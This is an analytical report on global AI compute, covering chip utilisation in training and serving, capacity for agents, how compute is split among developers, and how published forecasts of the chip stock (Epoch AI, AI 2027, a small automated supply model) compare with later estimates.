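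An H100 can perform at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in FP8, the 8-bit format that Epoch AI uses. The 16 million H100e that were probably running at the end of 2025 could therefore perform at most 1.0 × 10³⁰ operations in a year. If the chips were available 90% of the time and ran at 20% of their peak speed during that time, they would perform 1.8 × 10²⁹ useful operations a year.

That is the yearly rate at one date. If the stock grew 2.6-fold over the following year, its average size would be about 1.7 times its opening size, so the year's output would be about 1.7 times that rate.

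### Utilisation in training

Leading developers rarely publish their training utilisation, so the best-documented figures are from 2024 and are now out of date. Meta reported that its Llama 3 run reached 38–43% of the H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. H100e uses the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, so the same run reached 19–21% of that peak. Forecasters who apply Llama 3's 40% to a stock measured in H100e therefore overstate the useful work twofold.

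DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model mostly in 8-bit arithmetic. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ in total. DeepSeek used 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for China with the same peak speed. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, so utilisation was about 17%. About 20% is a reasonable assumption for training in 2026, but the true average could easily be half or double that.

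Most of the loss comes from waiting. A chip often has to wait for data from its memory, and chips that train one model together must repeatedly exchange results, so the slowest chip or link delays the rest. Failures waste less time than you might expect from how often they happen. Meta's run had many unplanned stoppages but still spent more than 90% of the time on productive training, because it could restart from a recently saved copy.

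### Utilisation in serving

Serving a model has two stages, prefill and decoding. During prefill, the chips process the user's whole input at once, which keeps their processors busy. During decoding, they produce the answer one token at a time. For every new token they read the model's weights (its learned numbers) from memory again, so the processors spend much of the time waiting.

Providers reduce this waste by serving many users together, because reading the weights once then produces a token for each of them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the timing for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user. Moving data takes 869 milliseconds for the group plus 0.5 milliseconds per user. If the rack can do both at the same time, the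 total time is that of the slower one.

| Users served together | Arithmetic (ms) | Moving data (ms) | Time processors are busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 919 | 16% |
| 400 | 600 | 1,069 | 56% |
| 870 | 1,305 | 1,304 | 100% |

Real racks take longer than these ideal times. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 and found that Nvidia GPUs reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes time spent moving data between GPUs. These losses, along with a small fixed delay for each token, cut the estimated output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

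The 65% applies only while arithmetic is the bottleneck, so it is too high for a fleet average. It is also a percentage of a different peak speed from the one used for H100e. Much of Kimi's arithmetic is in 4-bit, which a GB200 runs twice as fast as 8-bit, so multiplying a stock in H100e by 65% would mix two number formats.

Live services probably use chips less efficiently than benchmarks do. Demand falls at night, and a provider that promises quick answers cannot always wait to collect a large group of requests to process together. Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second, and beyond a certain size, a larger group only slows everyone's answers. Public data on idle hours are scarce, and datacentres' average power draw is a poor substitute because a chip also uses electricity while it waits for data from memory.

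### Why capacity for agents grew faster than peak compute

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), which introduces a benchmark based on coding agents, says that AI agents now dominate the traffic of serving systems. An agent's session can exceed a million tokens. To avoid processing all those tokens again at every step, the system stores intermediate results in a cache, and in the benchmark it can reuse more than 95% of them. This saves a lot of arithmetic but takes up memory.

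Kimi K2.6 needs about 35 kilobytes of cache per token, so a million-token session takes 35 gigabytes. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, which leaves room for about 370 such sessions after loading the model. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes and could hold about 575. Each GPU in either rack counts as about 2.5 H100e, so replacing a GB200 rack with a GB300 rack would increase the number of sessions by more than half but barely change the H100e total.

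Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measured this effect worldwide by combining chip sales with a broader index of chip performance, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Capacity grew 4.6-fold for serving agents but only 2.6-fold in 8-bit operations, which implies that the average H100e could do 77% more agent work than a year before (4.6 ÷ 2.6 = 1.77).

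Peak operations are probably a better guide to a chip's usefulness for training than for running agents, because training depends more on arithmetic. Ranking chips by peak operations can also be misleading. Nvidia's H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, but its memory is faster than an H100's.

The 77% gain covers a single year, so projecting it forward would be risky. Epoch AI's Kimi calculation gave a different result six months earlier. Capacity to serve Kimi grew 3.4-fold a year for both short and long inputs, the same rate as peak compute, while memory bandwidth grew 4.1-fold. That calculation used one model and a few fixed request sizes, and it processed each long input from the beginning instead of reusing a cache. Real agents reuse most of their input, so Li's index is probably the better guide to agent workloads.

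No single index can suit every agent, however. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that the balance of arithmetic, memory bandwidth and memory capacity varies substantially with the task, the model's design and the software. Other parts of the system can also slow agents. *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* (Swain, 2026) reports that researchers at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas found bottlenecks between CPUs and GPUs in multi-step work. Chips also differ in how easily they reach their listed speeds. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) found that Amazon's Trainium3, unlike Nvidia's GPUs, can reach its peak memory bandwidth with small data transfers.

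The choice of model can matter more than any of this. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated how many agents could run on the chips that projected memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 would allow. With the most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140–700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works about 4.2 times as many hours as an employee, so that work would take roughly 33–170 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents.

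### Why the world total is not one pool

Thousands of organisations control parts of the world's AI compute, and most of those parts already have a use, so nobody could direct the whole world total in H100e at one task.

Installed computing capacity is divided first among owners, and then among each owner's uses. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, but about half of that went to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as business users of Google's own models. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, shared the other half with products such as recommendation systems. According to outside estimates from mid-2025, Meta used about half of its capacity to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

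Installed chips are also spread across countries, which limits how they can be used. Epoch AI used customs records and Chinese production data to estimate that 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Export controls and data laws limit how freely companies can use capacity across borders. Distance also makes training harder, because training needs fast links between chips, although scattered chips can still serve users.

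Contracts then determine who can use a chip, often for years. Most of OpenAI's rental agreements are reportedly long-term. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on capacity that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own. OpenAI probably cannot switch those chips to research.

A company can still rent another company's capacity if it pays enough. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025.

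### How much the leading developers use

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. In September it published separate estimates for five developers.

| Developer, end of 2025 | H100e (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
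| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The median estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI add up to 3.55 million chips, or 22% of the 16 million running worldwide. If chips took six months to start running after they were sold, fewer were running worldwide and the three companies' share was 30%. A share of 25% is a convenient middle value.

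These developers have grown faster than the world total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose about 17-fold in two years, or roughly fourfold a year. Anthropic's rose from about 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later. The time before they reach the ceiling set by the world total depends on their starting share and the two growth rates:

years to the ceiling = ln(1 ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(developers' growth ÷ world growth)

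If the three developers start with a quarter of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world total grows by a factor of 2.6, their share grows by a factor of 1.54 a year and reaches 100% in ln 4 ÷ ln 1.54, or 3.2 years. They would be using every AI chip in the world by early 2029, and their compute could then grow no faster than the world total.

| Million H100e, end of year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
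|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 16 | 42 | 108 | 281 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Everyone else | 12 | 26 | 44 | 25 |
| Share of the three | 25% | 38% | 59% | 91% |

The last column shows why the limit would take effect sooner. Everyone else's capacity would keep growing until the spring of 2028, when the three developers' share would pass about 69%. After that, other users would have to give up chips they already had. Google, Meta and the Chinese companies whose chips are in the total would be unlikely to do that willingly.

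The result assumes that both growth rates stay constant and that the three developers can rent any chip in the world. It is very sensitive to the gap between the rates:

| Starting share | Developers' growth a year | World growth a year | Years to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 2.6 times | 3.2 |
| 30% | 4 times | 2.6 times | 2.8 |
| 25% | 4 times | 3 times | 4.8 |
| 25% | 3 times | 2.6 times | 9.7 |

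Fourfold growth in computing capacity is plausible for 2026. Outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of the year, which would be 2.5 to 3 times as much power, and newer chips provide more computing per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that spending on computing is growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI. Capacity normally grows faster than spending because chips get cheaper, but rents rose by about 30% in early 2026, so part of the extra spending covered higher rents. SpaceXAI may fall behind the other two because it now rents out part of its fleet.

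Once the leading developers reached the ceiling, they could sustain fourfold annual growth only if the whole industry grew that fast. Even allowing for better chips, Epoch AI calculates that AI capital spending would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Developers could also get more from the chips they have, but the gain would be limited: doubling utilisation from 20% to 40% would add as much usable compute as about nine months of growth at 2.6 times a year.

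## Forecasts built this way and how they compare with the record

Few published forecasts use every step of the stock-and-flow method. Some apply the minimum rule to a single training run, and others add up chip production without checking that there will be power to run the chips. Epoch AI's estimates of chips sold and running are the best record to compare the forecasts with, but most of these estimates could be off by a third or more, so the comparison clearly shows only large forecast errors.

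### Epoch AI's limits on one training run

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) estimates the largest training run that a developer could carry out in 2030. It calculates how large a run each of four limits would allow: power, chips, the supply of training data, and latency, which is the time each training step takes. The steps have to happen in order, so beyond some point extra chips cannot make a run finish sooner. Power and chips are also limits in the stock-and-flow model. Money is not one of the four limits because the estimate is of what would be technically possible if a company were willing to pay.

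| Limit in 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1–5 gigawatts) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many American sites (2–45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips (20–400 million H100e) | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. It expected electricity to be the first limit, followed by chips.

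The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4 × 10²⁵ operations and 16,000 H100s. At 1.7 kilowatts each, the chips needed 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times as large would need 5,000 times the power if nothing else changed, but Epoch AI expected three changes:

- **Hardware:** chips would do four times as many operations per watt.
- **Number format:** developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the operations per watt.
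- **Duration:** runs would last three times as long, which spreads the same work over more days.

Together these give a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24, so the run would need about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts.

Epoch AI assumed that American datacentre capacity would grow by 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. The company with the most AI capacity might have a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one training run, which gives about 8 gigawatts.

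The forecast of training runs has held up well so far. According to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database, the largest known run is the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 23 times as many as for Llama 3.1 405B, released in mid-2024. Growth of four times a year since then, the rate Epoch AI was testing, would have given about 20 times as many. If that rate continued, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would come in mid-2030. Larger runs may already exist, because about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no compute estimate.

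This is only a partial test, since Epoch AI was estimating a ceiling and companies could have chosen to stay well below it. The forecast of the power supply is easier to check, and it was much too low. The sites that Epoch AI now tracks, most of them in the United States, already have 20.4 gigawatts of facility power and hold less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. If the world total is about 44 gigawatts and the United States has 72% of it, the same as the US share of computing capacity sold, American AI datacentres have about 32 gigawatts and would have passed the 2030 figure four years early. Epoch AI called its growth assumption "arguably conservative" and noted that cloud companies could shift capacity from other uses to AI.

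The expected fourfold gain in energy efficiency is also arriving early. It would reduce the H100's 1.7 kilowatts to 0.43 kilowatts per H100e, and Nvidia's Rubin racks probably need 0.43 to 0.64.

The central estimate for chips was that 100 million H100e would be available to a single training run in 2030. Epoch AI assumed that one developer could gather 10–40% of the supply, so the world would need 250 million to 1 billion in total. To get there from the 16 million running at the end of 2025, the total would have to grow 1.7- to 2.3-fold a year. It grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, so the estimate still looks reasonable.

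### AI 2027's forecast of the world's stock

The compute forecast from AI 2027, published in April 2025, covers the whole world's stock of AI chips. It has the stock growing 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The growth rate is the product of two trends:

growth in H100e = 1.35 (computing power per unit of chip area) × 1.65 (chip area produced)

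The first factor extends a historical trend found by Epoch AI. The second is the expected yearly doubling in the supply of packaging and HBM, divided by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. In the forecast, processor wafers do not limit production before 2028, because AI chips used only about 3% of TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre output in 2023.

In the stock-and-flow model, this is a forecast of the chip-limited stock with a chip life of about four years. It calculates how much electricity and money the chips would need, but a shortage of either could not reduce the forecast total.

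AI 2027 measures chips by operations multiplied by the number of bits. For most chips, this gives the same ratios as Epoch AI's 8-bit measure, so AI 2027's H100e figures can be compared with estimates of chips sold.

| | AI 2027 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced in 2025 | 11 million H100e | About 13 million |
| Total available at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold |
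| Power needed at the end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | 30 gigawatts |
| Chips produced in 2026 | 25 million H100e | 25–33 million |
| AI datacentre spending in 2026 | $600 billion | $718 billion or more |
| Capital cost per H100e in 2026 | $24,000 | About $31,400 |

AI 2027's total for 2025 was 10% too low, but it was that close partly because two errors cancelled out. It put the stock at 4 million H100e at the end of 2023, about twice what later estimates of sales suggest. It then forecast 4.5-fold growth by the end of 2025, but the stock grew about tenfold.

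The excess in 2023 came mostly from companies other than Nvidia and from chips made before that year. AI 2027 estimated that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e in 2023, close to the 1.1 million in Epoch AI's quarterly data, and that other designers, mainly Google, added 0.8 million. Epoch AI estimates only 0.19 million for Google's TPUs. Its figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start in 2024, but those companies are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

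AI 2027 forecast the split between companies less accurately than the total. It expected xAI to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025, but the company had only about 0.62 million in all at the end of the year. It expected Google's total to reach about 4 million, while Epoch AI estimates that Google owned roughly 5 million. The forecast was more accurate for the leading developer, which it expected to average 1 million H100e during 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's capacity rose from about 400,000 to 1.7 million over the year, which also averages to about 1 million.

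The power figure was wrong by a factor of two because AI 2027 assumed 1 kilowatt of datacentre power for an H100 and 1.7 kilowatts for a B200. Better estimates are 1.7–2.0 and 2.5–2.9 kilowatts. The mistake did not affect the forecast stock of chips, because the forecast did not treat power as a limit. In a model with all four limits, it would have made the number of chips that the electricity supply could support far too high. AI 2027 also gives 62 gigawatts for the 100 million H100e of late 2027, but a fleet that averaged 1 kilowatt per H100e would need 100 gigawatts.

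AI 2027 correctly predicted that packaging and HBM would limit chip production in 2025. Epoch AI found in March 2026 that these, rather than processor dies, had been the bottlenecks. But 3-nanometre wafers became scarce in 2026, about two years before the wafer limit forecast in AI 2027. The forecast pooled 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre production and put AI's share of the total at no more than about 40% by 2027, so it could not show a shortage of 3-nanometre wafers alone.

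By the end of 2026, cumulative sales should be 45–53 million H100e, compared with the 40 million forecast in AI 2027. The total at the end of 2027 would be about 108–135 million if annual sales grew 2.5-fold again, or about 75–93 million if they grew by only 20%. AI 2027's forecast of 100 million lies between these outcomes and is still plausible.

### A model with all four limits

*Supply Capacity Model* is the only one of the three forecasts that applies the full minimum rule. It is a small, automatically generated model from May 2026, so its results are weak evidence about the world, and it is more useful as an example of how such a model works and can go wrong.

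| Scenario | H100e in 2040 | Useful operations in 2040 | Growth a year from 2024 | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 959 million | 1.65 × 10³¹ | 46% | Capex to 2036, then chips |
| Plentiful capex | 1,680 million | 2.89 × 10³¹ | 50% | Chips to 2027, capex to 2034, then chips |
| Scarce chips | 349 million | 6.54 × 10³⁰ | 38% | Capex to 2026, then chips |
| Scarce power and space | 387 million | 6.64 × 10³⁰ | 39% | Capex to 2026, then datacentre space |

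The documentation contains several mistakes. It puts the scarce-chips total for 2040 at about 25% of the base case, but the figures in the table give 40%. The stock and the useful operations listed for 2030 imply 37% utilisation, although utilisation in the model is supposed to rise from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2040.

A larger problem is that the model underestimates how much compute was already installed. Its base case has 8.6 million H100e available in 2025, when about 16 million were running. It gives 18.1 million for 2026, but the estimate in *Largest AI Data Center* was already 20.2 million for 31 March 2026, five weeks before the date on the model. The model defines an H100e by 16-bit operations, but this changes the ratios between most chips very little and cannot explain a gap this large.

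| Million H100e, end of year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Supply Capacity Model*, base case | 8.6 | 18 | 31 |
| AI 2027 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Sold, with sales growing 2.5-fold a year | 20 | 45–53 | 108–135 |
| Running one quarter after sale | 16 | 36–42 | 86–108 |

The error comes from *Input Provenance*, which lists the model's inputs. It puts the cost of a chip in 2024 at $30,000 and multiplies this by 2.2 to cover the server, network, building and power equipment, which makes $66,000 per H100e. Dividing the 2024 capex of $210 billion by $66,000 gives 3.18 million H100e, exactly the model's base stock for 2024. The capex limit therefore leaves out every chip that companies bought before 2024.

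The cost per H100e is also too high for later years. The model adds 5.4 million H100e in 2025 for $350 billion, or about $64,000 each. At the $35,000 used earlier, the same money would have bought 10 million. The model's AI capex for 2026 is $500 billion, well below the $718 billion that TrendForce's figures imply. Capex is the binding limit in the base case for 13 years, but at least at the start this is because the model's capex is too low and its cost per H100e is too high.

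The base case puts the world's stock in 2030 at 118 million H100e. The documentation describes this as anchored to Epoch AI's median of 100 million, but that figure was for one training run. The scarce-chips scenario also uses a figure for one training run as the world's stock, in this case Epoch AI's lower bound of 20 million. *Input Provenance* says that this input influences the results more than any other.

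### Whether power really never binds

According to the documentation, power does not limit installed compute in any scenario because of Epoch AI's 24-fold gain in efficiency. That gain combines a fourfold improvement in hardware with gains from 8-bit arithmetic and longer training runs. Only the hardware improvement belongs in a calculation of power per H100e. A run that lasts three times as long needs fewer chips at once, but each chip draws as much power as before. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic does not lower the power drawn by an H100 either.

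However, the model uses a 2.8-fold efficiency gain, not the 24-fold figure. *Input Provenance* has chip power falling from 0.7 kilowatts per H100e in 2024 to 0.25 in 2030, but attributes the fall to the 24-fold improvement, which would have given 0.03 kilowatts. The model's gain is smaller than Epoch AI's own hardware trend implies, so correcting the explanation would not make power the limiting factor.

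The finding fails for a different reason. The model's inputs can be put into its own formula:

electricity limit = datacentre power × share used for AI ÷ (chip power × server overhead × PUE)

The model has 38 gigawatts of power available in 2026, of which AI uses 85%. If chip power per H100e falls in a straight line from 2024 to 2030, it is 0.55 kilowatts in 2026. With a server overhead of 1.5 and a PUE of 1.2, AI's share can run about 33 million H100e. The same calculation gives 17 million for 2025. Both limits are well above the model's stock, so electricity does not constrain it. But they are below cumulative chip sales of 20 million by the end of 2025 and 45–53 million by the end of 2026. With realistic figures for chips and money, electricity would therefore have been the binding limit in both years.

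This shows that a limit can seem unimportant just because another limit is estimated too low. Electricity may not have been the actual limit, since the model's power figures are probably too low as well.

The datacentre limit has a similar weakness. In the scenario with scarce power and space, the electricity limit is the datacentre megawatts multiplied by 0.80, the share used for AI, and the datacentre limit is the same megawatts multiplied by the packing efficiency. Space is the tighter limit whenever the packing efficiency is below 0.80, so the result depends on two assumed fractions, not on evidence about buildings.

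The first version of the model, dated the same day, used placeholder inputs. Chips were the limit in its base case in 2030, and electricity was the limit in the scenario with scarce power and space. With new inputs, the limits became capital spending and datacentre space respectively, and the 2040 total in the scenario with scarce chips tripled.

### Testing how much each input matters

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input, holding the others fixed, and recording how far the result moves. It shows which inputs deserve the most research. *Supply Capacity Model* gives these approximate results for useful compute in 2040, as multiples of the base case:

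| Input changed in every year | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Chip shipments | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| AI datacentre power | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| Capex | 0.55 | 1.4 |

These results cannot all be right. The documentation says that chips are the binding limit in 2040, so under a minimum rule, doubling capex would add nothing. Raising a limit increases the minimum only if that limit is the lowest, so at most one limit can have this effect on its own at a given date. Yet both shipments and capex appear to do so.

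The invented example from earlier illustrates a consistent table. In year 2, its limits were 68 million H100e for chips, 80 million for electricity, 75 million for space and 73 million for capital spending.

| Limit changed | Stock if halved (millions) | Stock if raised by 20% (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 34.0 | 73.0 |
| Electricity | 40.0 | 68.0 |
| Space | 37.5 | 68.0 |
| Capex | 36.5 | 68.0 |
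| All four | 34.0 | 81.6 |

Even a limit with slack can greatly reduce the total if the forecaster has overestimated it. Halving any one of the four limits cuts the total by at least 41%. Chips are the only limit that increases the total when raised alone, and they add just 7% before capex binds. Raising all four by 20% adds the full 20%. A table that changes one input at a time therefore leaves out most of the possible increase, and in practice the limits often rise together.

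### The packaging forecasts of 2023

Forecasters have more than once underestimated how fast AI suppliers would expand, most clearly in packaging. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) compares old market forecasts with later results. One forecast from August 2023 put the industry's CoWoS capacity at about 15,000 wafers a month, rising to 20,000–25,000 in the second half of 2024 and 25,000–30,000 in 2025. It gave little chance of packaging being a serious bottleneck after 2024.

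By January 2025, another forecast had TSMC alone passing 80,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. Bajarin concludes from this figure that the 2023 forecast was too low by a factor of 2.7 to 3.2. But 80,000 was also a forecast, and it was a little too high. Epoch AI collected estimates of 65,000–75,000 for the end of 2025, so capacity was 2.2 to 3 times the 2023 forecast.

The August 2023 forecast underestimated demand even more than capacity. Capacity reached more than twice the predicted level, yet the large chip designers were still using nearly all of it in early 2025, and TSMC described packaging as tight in July 2026. If demand had been as low as the forecast implied, many packaging lines would have been idle.

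Bajarin also lists forecasts for other parts of the supply chain. In several cases he compares an old forecast with his firm's new one, which shows only that analysts changed their minds. The table includes cases with an actual result.

| Date and subject of forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023: memory sales in 2024 | $130 billion | $165 billion |
| January 2024: all chip sales in 2024 | $645 billion | $631 billion |
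| January 2024: all chip sales in 2025 | $718 billion | $796 billion |
| May 2024: world datacentre capex in 2027 | $500 billion | Four companies' total capex passed $515 billion in nine months of 2026 |

The last result includes some spending on warehouses and offices, but it came a year early and covers only four companies. The forecasts for the whole chip industry were much closer. A forecast of the industry total can be accurate without showing a large shift towards AI, which is why London Economics International went wrong when it applied the industry's growth rate to AI chips.

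### Where the errors come from

**Treating supply as fixed.** A supplier's published plans reflect the orders it has at the time. The 2023 packaging forecast and Epoch AI's 2024 power forecast both stayed close to such plans or to utilities' expected growth, and buyers then paid for more supply. AI 2027 made the opposite mistake, forecasting that raw packaging output would double each year when TSMC planned 1.6-fold growth. Capacity grew about 1.7-fold in 2025, so a supplier's plan can be the better guide over a single year.

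**Treating related limits as independent lowers the forecast.** When demand for AI rises, companies raise their capex, chip makers expand and developers order more turbines, so the limits tend to rise together. Suppose each of four limits is equally likely to allow 30 million or 50 million H100e, and the lowest one sets the stock. If the limits always move together, the average stock is 40 million. If they are independent, all four are high only one time in 16, and the average stock is about 31 million. A simulation that draws the limits independently will therefore forecast too small a stock, even if its estimate of each limit is right on average.

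Prices also move with demand, which can hide forecast errors. AI 2027's figure for spending in 2026 was at least a sixth too low, but so was its cost per H100e. The spending above the forecast therefore bought fewer additional chips than it would have at the forecast cost.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year comes from an unusual period that includes the surge of 2023. Applied to the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, that rate would give 218 million two years later, while AI 2027's rate of 2.25-fold a year would give 101 million. Juniewicz and You found slower growth since 2024, which supports a figure much nearer 101 million.

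*Supply Capacity Model* took two numbers from a careful study without their definitions. It treated the number of chips for one training run as a world total, and it cited a gain that came partly from longer training runs as if it came entirely from improved chips. A reader who checked only that the source existed would have missed both mistakes.

Forecasts of when particular projects will finish, by contrast, have tended to be too early. Four of the five datacentres that Epoch AI expected to reach 1 gigawatt by July 2026 appear to have been late or still smaller than expected. The world's capacity still grew faster than AI 2027 had predicted, because companies started enough projects to make up for the delays. A forecaster who adds up named sites should therefore allow for late openings and for sites not yet announced.
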